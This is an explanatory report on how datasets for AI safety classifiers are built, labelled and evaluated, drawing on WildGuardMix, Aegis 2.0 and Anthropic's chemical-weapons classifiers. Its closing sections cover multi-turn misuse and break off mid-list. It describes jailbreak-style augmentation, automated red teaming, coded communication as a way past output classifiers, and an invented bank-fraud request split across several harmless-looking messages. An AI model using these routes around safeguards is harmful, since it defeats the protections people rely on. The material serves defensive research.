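Reusing data saves money and makes classifiers easier to compare, but a test may then contain text related to the training data. GLiGuard's benchmarks, for example, include the test portions of WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. Even if no test item appears word for word in the training set, prompts from the same group of testers will resemble one another, and the classifier may score higher than it would on prompts from new users.

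Licences are another constraint. Ghosh and colleagues argue that none of ToxicChat, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix is fully suitable for training commercial products. GPT-4 generated about 85% of WildGuardMix's training data, Alpaca was trained on the output of OpenAI models, and Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument, since commercial use is Aegis 2.0's main selling point, but the team did follow it in their own work. They chose a model with a permissive licence to write responses and decided against using the WildGuard classifier to label them.

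### What each source contributes

Rao and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed one part of the data, retrained the classifier and compared the results. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. "Direct" prompts ask for something openly, and "adversarial" ones use jailbreak techniques.

| Data removed | Training items removed | Prompts, public benchmarks | Prompts, WildGuardMix test | Responses, public benchmarks |
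|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Synthetic adversarial prompts | about 40,400 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Synthetic direct prompts | about 31,500 | 83.6 | 89.8 | 81.3 |
| Prompts from real users | 1,888 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Prompts from annotators | 9,491 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.4 |

The real users' prompts had by far the largest effect per prompt. Removing them lowered the average on public prompt benchmarks by 2.2 points, almost as much as removing 31,500 synthetic direct prompts did. Most of that drop came from ToxicChat, the only benchmark in the group made entirely of messages from chatbot users, where F1 fell by 10.3 points.

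The score on WildGuardMix's own test hardly changed, because that test contains only synthetic prompts. A team that tested only on data from its own generator would have concluded that the real prompts were useless.

Some of the real prompts in WildGuardMix come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes conversations from the Vicuna demo, and ToxicChat comes from that demo too. The ToxicChat result may therefore mean that the classifier became better at handling one website's visitors rather than real users in general. Even so, fewer than 2,000 prompts made a clear difference, and a developer could collect that many from a small trial of a new product.

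Removing the annotators' prompts lowered the score for judging responses by 6 points, even though those prompts came without responses. One possible explanation is that BeaverTails, one of the public response benchmarks, takes its questions from the same red-team data. The classifier would then have been trained on prompts very similar to those in the test.

Rao and colleagues conclude that every source is essential. Removing any source lowered the average scores on the public benchmarks, which supports this conclusion. But on their own test, removing the synthetic direct prompts raised the score for prompts by almost a point.

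### Hard negatives

The choice of harmless examples affects a classifier as much as the choice of harmful ones. A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. Take two invented prompts:

- How can I read my texts on my laptop?
- How can I read my ex-wife's texts on my laptop?

The two prompts differ only in whose messages the user wants to read. Under a rule against invading other people's privacy, the first is a hard negative and the second is harmful.

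Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful prompts about reading text messages and 1,000 harmless prompts about cooking and travel. A classifier would get all 2,000 right whether it flagged every mention of text messages or only attempts to read someone else's. The data doesn't favour the second, better rule, and the topic is usually the easier pattern to learn. If the developer adds 200 harmless questions about the user's own messages, a classifier that flags every mention of text messages will get those 200 wrong, and training will push it away from that rule.

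Single words can mislead a classifier in the same way. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. They had GPT-4 write ten kinds of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, including prompts with double meanings, figures of speech, questions about historical events and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts that discuss sensitive subjects directly.

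The team did something similar for jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks rely on an elaborate scenario, so a classifier could learn to flag every elaborate scenario, including a harmless role-playing game. WildGuardMix therefore has 15,750 harmless and 15,778 harmful synthetic prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, so the style alone is almost useless for telling them apart. The synthetic direct prompts are less balanced, with about 16,500 harmful and 6,000 harmless.

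A hard negative is useful only if its label is right. Suppose a developer asks a model for harmless questions about poisons, and it writes one that a toxicologist would call dangerous. If that question is labelled "harmless", the classifier learns to let similar ones through. Such mistakes become more likely as examples get closer to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, and Anthropic ran into this problem when it generated training data about chemical weapons.

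### Anthropic's pipeline, step by step

Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful part covers obtaining, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The harmless part covers ordinary chemistry (such as the chemistry of cooking), harmless subjects outside chemistry (such as gardening), and harmful subjects outside chemistry (such as counterfeiting money).

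This classifier's only task is to detect chemical-weapons work, so its training data labels requests for counterfeit banknotes as harmless. Without such examples, the classifier might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

The team then used a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, to write queries for each category. An ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful ones. The helpful-only model also wrote both harmful and harmless outputs for the queries.

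For example, a constitution for bank fraud might have one rule that classifies writing messages that impersonate a bank as harmful, and another that classifies explaining how banks contact their customers as harmless. The model could use the harmful rule to generate a request for a fake security alert, then write one output containing the alert and another containing only advice on recognising fake alerts. The developer already knows the intended label of each text, so nobody has to read and label it by hand.

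The pipeline's main weakness is that if the model writes a harmless answer when it should have written a harmful one, the wrong label goes into the training set. Refusals are the most obvious case, since even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses. Sharma and colleagues therefore had another language model filter refusals out of both the queries and the outputs. Otherwise, the classifier would have learned to flag refusals as harmful.

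After filtering, the team augmented the data by making altered copies of each example. They translated texts into other languages, paraphrased them, varied the operator's instructions to the model, and applied jailbreak techniques, sometimes in combination. Ideally, an altered copy keeps the original's meaning and therefore its label, as when a fake bank alert is translated into Portuguese. Augmentation makes the data more varied in language and style but adds no new kinds of harm.

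Altering a prompt can accidentally change its meaning. When Sharma and colleagues built a test set of altered prompts, they compared the answer to each one with the answer to the original question, and discarded prompts whose answers overlapped too little. The same check would make sense for training data, because a paraphrase that drops the dangerous detail should no longer be labelled "harmful".

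The team added one kind of harmful example defined by its form. They trained the input classifier to block attempts to establish coded communication with the model, whatever the hidden content, because a coded output could get past the output classifier. The input classifier would probably also block hobbyists who want to play with ciphers.

The team next automated red teaming by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known kinds of attack and having it write new ones, including long ones that ran over several messages. At first, classifiers trained on all the attacks that counted as successful flagged too many innocent prompts, because many of those attacks had produced something harmful without answering the original question. The team then compared each result with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough.

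They balanced the remaining attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. But the team left both out for the chemical-weapons classifiers because, in preliminary experiments, the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the labels noisier. An earlier system with a broader CBRN constitution had improved when the team added this kind of data, so the effect seems to depend on how well the generated examples fit the rules.

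The last part of the dataset was a fixed pool of harmless queries and answers, which Anthropic collected from outside contractors rather than from its customers' conversations. This protects privacy, but contractors paid to write sample questions have some of the same limitations as red teamers.

### Which parts of the recipe Anthropic tested

In a controlled experiment, Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the synthetic data from the constitution's harmless rules but kept the contractors' pool. Including the harmless-rule data improved robustness, the ability to stop attacks, by over 40%.

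Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones, probably because they let the operator set a lower threshold for blocking. Without enough harmless examples, the classifier gives many innocent questions high scores. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, and more attacks get through.

The team also removed each of the three harmless groups in turn. Every removal reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. This suggests that even examples far from chemistry, such as gardening, are worth including. But removing a group also shrinks the training set, so some of the loss may come from having less data. The experiment covers only one subject and classifiers built from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

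The rest of the team's advice on data has weaker support. They warn that they haven't rigorously validated all of it in controlled experiments. The table sorts the main points by the evidence the team reports.

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write rules for harmless content as well as harmful content | Controlled experiments |
| Include harmless content from several areas | Controlled experiments, with the limits above |
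| Check that generated attacks really obtain harmful answers | Worse results on automated tests with loosely relevant attacks |
| Keep "harmless" examples from crossing into harmful categories | Preliminary experiments |
| Add a harmless category for whatever the last version wrongly flagged | Preliminary experiments |
| Filter out refusals and off-topic text | The team's practical experience |

The advice to filter out refusals is hard to doubt even without an experiment, since a refusal labelled "harmful" is mislabelled. The advice to keep harmless examples away from the boundary is more debatable, because it seems to conflict with using hard negatives, which are useful because they are close to it. The two are compatible if hard negatives resemble harmful examples in wording but still have clear labels. For example, the question about an ex-wife's texts is worded almost identically to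 its harmless partner, but few annotators would disagree about the label of either. The examples to avoid are those whose labels experts would dispute, or that the model that wrote them couldn't classify reliably.

The harmless data still had some gaps. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The constitution may also have contributed. Its harmless rules mostly concern everyday products, industry and school chemistry, so the classifier probably had few harmless examples of research-level chemistry. Adding rules for advanced chemistry would be a simple way to test this, though experts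 would have to check the generated examples.

### How good is synthetic data?

The main advantage of synthetic data is that a developer can decide how many examples each category gets and write harmful and harmless versions of the same request, neither of which is possible with logs. Synthetic data is also quick to generate, so when Sharma and colleagues noticed a weakness during development, they could adapt the classifiers without collecting data by hand. Classifiers trained on more generated data also caught more attacks at the same limits on false positives. For chemical weapons, developers have hardly any alternative, because they can't wait for thousands of real attempts.

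The most common complaint about generated text is that it is too uniform. Language models tend to write complete, well-punctuated requests that state their purpose. Real users make typing errors, paste in half a document, or refer to something they assume the model knows. Hoover and colleagues try to add variety by giving the generator an invented user for each conversation, with an age, job, location, hobbies and personality. This probably changes what the conversations are about more than how the users write, since a model can be given a frightened 15-year-old and still write her messages in formal, well-punctuated sentences.

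Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak techniques from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then had a model apply combinations of them to its own prompts. People have therefore used these techniques, although a model wrote the final text. This seems a good compromise for attacks, where technique matters a lot, but it helps less with ordinary requests, which have no technique to copy.

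Synthetic data also contains the mistakes of the models that produce and label it. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators on 500 items. They agreed on 92% of labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. The team treats this as confirmation of high quality, but GPT-4 and the annotators still disagreed on almost one response in five. Some of these disagreements are surely borderline cases where either label is defensible, but others are errors that a classifier trained on the data will learn to repeat.

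Automatic labels are a risk with real prompts too. WildGuardMix labels its 1,888 prompts from real users with OpenAI's moderation tool. In the ToxicChat tests, 84% of the messages that the 2023 version of that tool flagged were toxic, but it caught only 12% of all the toxic messages. If it missed as many here, some of the 944 real prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful. A few days of human labelling would fix this and would probably be worthwhile, given how much these prompts contributed.

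The best evidence for synthetic data comes from Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers, which were trained mostly on generated text but raised refusals by less than half a percentage point on 5,000 real Claude conversations. Anthropic set the classifiers' thresholds using real conversations from WildChat and a public benchmark for over-refusal, so such conversations can be useful even if a developer never trains on them.

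The same classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry questions from WildChat that the guarded model hadn't refused. The average over all traffic doesn't show this because most people never ask about chemistry, but someone who does, such as a chemistry teacher, would notice it.

The evidence about attacks is less direct. The large drop in attack success rate with these classifiers comes from automated tests with synthetic attacks. The human testers in the bounty programme worked on an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude traffic, far too much for a usable product. Synthetic attacks can show that a classifier handles techniques its developers thought of, including some they kept out of training. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined person with a new technique.

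Developers who can afford only a little real data should probably use it where generated text is weakest. They could carefully label a few thousand messages from their service's own users and split them between training and a separate test set. They could then generate examples of the rare harms and most of the hard negatives, and pay experts to check the examples closest to the boundary.

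## Who labels the examples, and how are the labels reviewed?

Annotators may be hired professionals, students, domain experts or language models. All of them make mistakes, so most projects have someone check the labels. People often call this peer review, a term that covers two different activities.

### Two kinds of peer review

In item-level review, fellow annotators or domain experts check individual labels. They can catch errors of fact and slips, such as overlooking the word "not". They can also find clauses of the labelling policy that people interpret differently. But they apply the same policy as the original annotators, so they won't notice if the policy is wrong. If the self-harm rule penalises a helpful answer, three careful annotators will all penalise it. Reviewers also see only the items in the dataset, so they can't tell what it leaves out.

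When developers submit a paper about their dataset to a conference or journal, referees review the dataset as a whole. They can ask where the prompts came from, whether the test set overlaps with the training set, and whether annotators agreed often enough to support the paper's claims, but they can't relabel the data. WildGuardMix appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its training set has 86,759 items, so a referee who spent a minute on each would need more than 1,400 hours. Acceptance is some evidence that the method was reasonable, but very little evidence that any particular label is right.

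### From pilot to release

A thorough labelling process starts with a pilot in which every annotator labels the same small set of examples. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 prompts for AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 difficult prompts labelled by six university students. Mo and colleagues, who built the GuardZoo benchmark from nine earlier datasets, reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent work with many errors back for revision.

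The pilot usually exposes gaps in the guidelines. Half the annotators might label a request for a sample scam email harmful, while the other half label it safe because they assume it is for staff training. The developer then adds a clause to cover such requests. Ferrao and colleagues finalised their guidelines after the pilot. Ghosh and colleagues, who built Aegis 2.0, kept updating a list of common questions throughout the project and held group training every two weeks or as needed. Guidelines often have to be revised later, but labels from before and after a change may follow different rules.

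In the main round, two people label each prompt independently, because someone who sees a colleague's label will tend to accept it. Ferrao and colleagues hid both the other annotators' answers and the original dataset's label.

A third person, the adjudicator, then decides the final label for each disagreement and should also record the reason. Correcting the label is enough if one annotator misread the prompt, but the rule needs revising if both annotators read it sensibly and reached different answers. Items that depend on technical knowledge go to a domain expert.

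Auditors then check a random sample of finished labels, including those on which both annotators agreed. If they check 300 random items and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Project leads for Ghosh and colleagues' Aegis 2.0 dataset audited 10–15% of each portion and sent annotators corrections with short explanations. They also gave annotators at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels.

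Finally, the developer releases the dataset with a version number. Each label should come with the policy version it was based on, the individual annotators' votes and the adjudicator's decision. If the rule about scam emails later changes, the developer can find the affected prompts and relabel only those.

### When an item needs a specialist

Weapons and cyber items need a specialist when the label depends on a technical fact that an ordinary annotator can't check. This is more common for responses than for prompts. Anyone can label many of the prompts, such as a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. But a layperson may not be able to tell whether the model's answer contains dangerous detail, textbook chemistry or plausible nonsense.

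Cybersecurity examples raise the same problem. A short program that scans a network could be a routine tool for an administrator or part of an attack, and an annotator who can't read code has to guess which from the surrounding text. For nuclear weapons, the only people able to check the labels may work for a government agency.

Developers can save money by having ordinary annotators pass only difficult items to specialists. But ordinary annotators won't pass on a dangerous question that looks innocent to them, so specialists should also check a random sample of the items they labelled harmless. Specialists need training in the policy too, because a virologist, for example, knows which details are dangerous but may overestimate how many people already know them.

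Dataset papers sometimes call annotators experts when they aren't specialists. The adjudicators whom Mo and colleagues describe as expert judges were long-term annotators at a data company who had trained on the taxonomy and passed a qualifying exam. Over 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. That background seems adequate for judging harassment, but less so for the hundreds of GuardZoo samples about cyberattacks.

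### Agreement beyond chance

Developers often report the percentage of items on which annotators agree. This can be misleading when most items are harmless. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 prompts:

| | B: harmful | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 prompts, or 92%. But an annotator who labelled everything "safe" without reading it would agree with A on 90%.

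Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own overall share of harmful labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here each annotator labels 10% of the prompts harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of prompts and "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the annotator who never reads the prompts gets a 0.

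The lower figure gives a better idea of how well these two people would agree on prompts that may be harmful. Of the 140 prompts that at least one of them labelled harmful, they agreed on only 60.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as the annotators. If half the prompts were harmful, 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful prompts is therefore risky. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two people with the same misconception will agree.

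Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74% for Aegis 2.0, without a correction for chance. It is unclear whether this refers to the choice between "safe", "unsafe" and "Needs Caution" or to the full list of categories. If it refers to the three labels, their shares in the dataset imply a kappa of roughly 0.56. If it refers to the full list, chance agreement would be lower and kappa higher.

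### Relabelling difficult prompts

For AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues re-examined prompts from WildGuardMix, whose training labels come largely from models. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and chose prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these used adversarial wording, such as a fictional scenario around a harmful request.

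The annotators wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to obtain, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". The team later merged the four ratings into two labels, safe and harmful. These labels differed from WildGuardMix's on 27.5% of prompts. The annotators changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

The share of wrong labels in WildGuardMix as a whole is probably much lower than 27.5%, because the team deliberately chose prompts that classifiers found difficult.

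Many of the changed labels may not have been errors. More than one annotator labelled 225 of the prompts, with a kappa of 0.55, which corresponds to about 78% agreement if the harmful and safe labels were roughly balanced. The AIMS labels matched those in WildGuardMix 72.5% of the time, so the original labels apparently differed from a student annotator's only slightly more often than another student's would have. The other 1,050 prompts had one annotator each, so most of the AIMS labels reflect a single person's judgement.

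Ferrao and colleagues also tested whether the new labels were better for training. They changed only the labels and kept the same prompts, models and training procedure. Average F1 on held-out tests rose from 0.800 with the WildGuardMix labels to 0.811 with the human ones. Adding the annotators' descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822.

This is the right kind of experiment, but the labels alone improved the score by only 0.011. That gain could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for another classifier in the same study, which scored 0.818, ran from 0.807 to 0.830. The result suggests that relabelling the most difficult prompts helps slightly, and that asking annotators to explain what the user wants may add a similar gain.

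Systematic errors do much more damage. For example, the single human verdict on each Aegis 2.0 exchange mislabels polite refusals of unsafe prompts. Ghosh and colleagues compared classifiers trained on those verdicts with ones trained on the response labels from their jury of three models. The table gives the range of F1 scores across six training set-ups for classifying responses on two tests. One of these tests, XSTest, focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

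| Source of response labels | WildGuardMix test | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdict on the whole exchange | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Jury of three models | 0.74–0.77 | 0.79–0.89 |
| WildGuard classifier | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The human annotators had answered a different question from the one the classifier needed to learn, and annotating the whole exchange more carefully wouldn't have fixed that. The jury's labels were far better for this purpose, even though models produced them.

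### The case for model annotators

The most obvious reason to label with models is that they save time. The students who labelled AIMS took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. At that pace, one person would need about 30,000 hours, or roughly 15 working years, to label each of the 1.9 million samples once. Liu and colleagues relabelled that many with a single model for DT-Guard.

Models can also apply a long policy to the last item as carefully as to the first, because they don't get tired. On some tasks, they agree with a person almost as often as another person does. Ferrao and colleagues used the model Gemma-3-27B to judge whether generated descriptions of a user's intent misrepresented the prompt. On 100 examples, the model agreed with a domain expert 74% of the time, while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time.

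Different models can disagree even when each one labels consistently. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) gave 20 models the same instructions for labelling conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. One model wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless conversations and another flagged 90%. These harmless conversations were unusually difficult because earlier models had already flagged them. Still, a developer who picked one annotator model without testing it could get either result.

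Mo and colleagues first labelled GuardZoo's samples with three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku), accepting a label only if all three agreed on both safety and categories. The models agreed on 20,133 samples, and people adjudicated the remaining 12,327. Saving human effort for the disputes is sensible, but it means people decided only 38% of the labels in what the paper calls a human-annotated benchmark. Any mistake that all three models shared would have gone straight into the dataset. The paper also reports no agreement statistic for the human adjudicators.

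The Aegis 2.0 jury consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B. Ghosh and colleagues chose these models and their instructions by comparing their labels with those of the WildGuard classifier on 2,000 samples. They left out a fourth model, Nemotron-4-340B, because its labels correlated strongly with those of the two Mistral models. But the two Mistral models themselves come from the same company, which also made the model that wrote most of the responses. Because the team used WildGuard as the standard, the selection favoured juries that shared its mistakes.

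Ren and colleagues relied on models even more. They collected 43,851 conversation snippets that Replika users had posted on Reddit and had three models screen them all. Three more models then screened the 8,666 snippets that at least two of the first three had flagged. The team selected 2,295 snippets that at least four of the six models had flagged, and kept 2,123 after removing noise. The benchmark therefore excludes any harmful snippet that fewer than two of the first three models flagged.

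One trained annotator labelled the 2,123 conversations. The kappa between these labels and the most common answer from 20 models was 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the models' predictions, and the team used the final labels to score the same 20 models. This probably raised the scores, since the annotator would have been more likely to reconsider a label when most models disagreed with it. Review by a second person who couldn't see the predictions would have been a better check.

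### How much is a unanimous vote worth?

A vote among several annotators corrects mistakes only if they tend to make different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

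effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With n = 10 and r = 0.21, this is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. Three models with the same correlation would be worth about 2.1.

Even a modest correlation between two models' errors makes shared mistakes much more common. If each model mislabels 10% of items, both will be wrong on 1% of items if their errors are independent, and on 2.9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.21. When there are only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong also agree, so their mistake looks like a confident answer.

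*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select its answer. These figures don't apply directly to safety labels, which differ from legal questions, but the same problem could arise wherever models learned from similar data.

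*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which supports Mo and colleagues' choice of models from three companies. It also reports higher correlations among more accurate models, so replacing the panel with better models could reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

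Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. When judges agree, the label may be right or the judges may share a bias. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method that updates the probability of each explanation as new judgements arrive. Both approaches need some reliable evidence from outside the panel. For GuardZoo, people could have labelled a few hundred of the unanimous samples without seeing the models' answers. This would have added little work to the 12,327 adjudications, and it would have tested the 62% of labels that nobody otherwise had a reason to question.

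Model annotators seem suitable for clear cases and simple questions, such as whether a response is a refusal, but they are a poor choice as the only check on subtle harm. All 20 models that Ren and colleagues tested had a precision below 80% for manipulation, so more than a fifth of the conversations each model labelled as manipulation did not belong in that category.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

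Developers usually assume that each example has a correct label and treat disagreement between labellers as error. A classifier needs one label for each example, and many split votes do come from tiredness, misreading or vague rules. On this view, training labellers further and taking a majority vote bring the labels closer to the truth.

Others argue that people can disagree because the same text affects them differently. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The history of lynching may explain the gap, though the percentages are rough because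 each group had only about two dozen people.

A majority vote would hide this difference, because the dataset would record only the winning label. With a small team, that label would also depend on who was in it. If three raters were chosen at random from a group where 70% say "unsafe", the majority would say "unsafe" 78% of the time, compared with 30% of the time for a group where 36% say it.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) collected over 2.5 million safety ratings of chatbot conversations from almost 300 people. Raters in a diverse pool disagreed with each other much more than raters in a uniform one, though some demographic characteristics mattered more than others. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) also found differences between groups rating images combined with text. These differences complicate quality control, because a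 developer who dismisses annotators for often disagreeing with the majority may remove careless people but also the only people who recognise a particular insult.

Repeating the labelling can help distinguish real disagreement between groups from random slips, which should not recur in the same groups on the same items. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes a study in which 40 people rated each of 990 conversations on 24 safety characteristics, and a repeat four months later with a mostly different pool of raters. Each round produced about 950,000 answers, which few developers could afford for a training set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that panels of models capture patterns of human disagreement poorly, so models are not a cheap substitute.

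How to treat a split vote among labellers depends on the question. A specialist should decide whether a procedure would produce a nerve agent, because that question has a correct answer and a split vote among laypeople mostly shows that they don't know it. When labellers disagree about whether a joke demeans a religious group, there is no correct answer of that kind, but the developer can learn something from the split about how users will react. The developer still has to choose a threshold for blocking, but can choose it knowing who objects. Publishing individual votes alongside the final label takes almost no extra work and lets later users of the dataset make a different choice.

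### Exposure to disturbing material

Labelling this data means reading a lot of unpleasant text. Aegis 2.0 has 86,736 human annotations from a team that averaged twelve people over six months, or about 7,200 each. Annotators labelled 52% of the samples "unsafe" by majority vote. If the work was evenly shared, each person read roughly 3,700 unsafe items, or nearly 30 a working day.

When models screen items first, people have fewer to read, but a larger share of them are harmful. The single annotator for AICompanionBench read 2,123 conversations instead of 43,851. Of those 2,123, about 78% ended up in a harmful category, and nearly half involved sexual behaviour.

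Ghosh and colleagues asked for volunteers, told them in advance about the material and had them sign an acknowledgement. Project leads met each annotator regularly to check that they were comfortable continuing. Mo and colleagues report that they gave annotators pay and benefits well above the regional average and attended to their wellbeing. Ferrao and colleagues let annotators skip any prompt they didn't want to label. This option matters because the annotators were students doing the work as part of a course, where refusing outright might have been awkward. The team removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because annotators had used the skip option. But annotators could also use it for nonsensical and repeated prompts, so the figure doesn't show how many prompts they skipped because the content was too upsetting.

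These precautions are sensible, but the papers include no measurements of distress, so readers can't tell how well they worked. A short confidential survey before, during and after the project would provide some evidence.

Exposure to disturbing text may affect the labels as well as the annotators. Under the Aegis 2.0 instructions, annotators consider whether a text makes them uncomfortable, and someone who has read thousands of threats may no longer react to a mild one. Shorter assignments would help with both problems, though the developer would have to train more people. Double labelling increases exposure, because each additional check on a disturbing item requires another person to read it.

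## Why can a conversation reveal what single prompts hide?

The simplest way to use a prompt-level classifier on a conversation is to score each message alone and take the highest score:

conversation score = max(score of message 1, score of message 2, …, score of message n)

Scoring a conversation by its highest-scoring message works when a single message reveals the user's harmful intent. It can't detect harm that comes from how messages combine, because the score depends on only one message. If five messages each score below the threshold, so does the conversation, whether one person sent all five or five strangers sent one each. The order of the messages doesn't affect the score either.

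If each message in a harmful conversation looks ordinary, the correct label for each one read alone is "harmless". A classifier that learned those labels perfectly would still let the whole conversation through, so better prompt-level labels wouldn't fix the problem.

### Five ordinary messages

In this invented conversation, one user sends five messages, and each has a common innocent explanation.

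| Message | Who else might send it |
|---|---|
| 1. How do banks word their fraud alerts? | Someone who has just received one |
| 2. Do people in their eighties usually answer texts? | A clinic that wants patients to confirm appointments |
| 3. My neighbour Ruth is 82. Would her bank text her? | A helpful neighbour |
| 4. Write a polite text asking someone to ring a number today. | A plumber or a school |
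| 5. Take my name out and make it sound more official. | The secretary of a club |

Together, the messages suggest that the user is preparing to impersonate Ruth's bank. Message 5 adds a lot to that suspicion, but it means little alone because "it" refers to a text from earlier in the conversation. An exchange classifier would also have the model's answer, but that answer is only an official-sounding request to ring a number, which a doctor's surgery might also send.

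The operator could lower the threshold until message 5 exceeded it. The classifier would then flag everybody who wants a text to sound official.

The order of messages can also matter. A question about whether banks can trace a payment is natural after a user has described losing money. The same question is more worrying if the user asks it first and then wants help persuading somebody to pay.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines one version of this problem, in which a user splits a harmful goal into several requests that together accomplish it, though none does so alone. A rule that prohibits only requests that accomplish the goal by themselves would therefore permit every one of them.

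### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that the odds of a conversation being an attempt at fraud are 1 to 10,000 before anyone reads it. Suppose also that each of the five messages is ten times as common in fraudulent conversations as in innocent ones. This ratio is the message's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, the odds grow tenfold with each one.

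| Messages read | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A classifier that scores each message separately never puts the odds of fraud above 1 to 1,000. An operator who acted on its flags at those odds would disturb 1,000 innocent people for each fraudster. Scored together, the five messages would justify stopping the conversation.

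But this calculation is far too optimistic, because messages in innocent conversations are also related. Someone worried about an elderly neighbour will probably ask about bank alerts, then about older people and texts, then about the neighbour's own bank. After the first message, the others are less surprising, so they add less evidence. If the first message has a likelihood ratio of 10 and each later one only doubles the odds, the combined ratio is 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 instead of 100,000. The final odds are then about 1 to 63, or a probability of 1.6%. This is 16 times the probability after one message, which might justify a closer check but certainly not closing an account.

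Assuming that messages are independent can also underestimate the evidence of fraud. Suppose two messages each appear in 10% of fraudulent conversations and 10% of innocent ones, so neither alone helps tell the two apart. If they appear together in 5% of the fraudulent conversations but only 0.1% of the innocent ones, the pair has a likelihood ratio of 50.

The main argument for conversation-level data is that a developer can't estimate these joint frequencies from separate prompts, however large the dataset. That requires whole conversations with labels, including many innocent ones on the same subjects.

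*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives an example of how adding up risk over a conversation can badly mislead. With a threshold set on one dataset, its scoring method flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample of ordinary chats. It flagged none of roughly 1,000 after the threshold was reset on different data. A learned version flagged 12% or 20%, depending on which data set its threshold. Even these figures may be too favourable, since a keyword filter had already removed chats with known unsafe terms.

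### How harmful requests spread over several messages

Attackers have several general ways of using a conversation:

- In gradual escalation, the user starts from a harmless subject and moves towards a harmful one.
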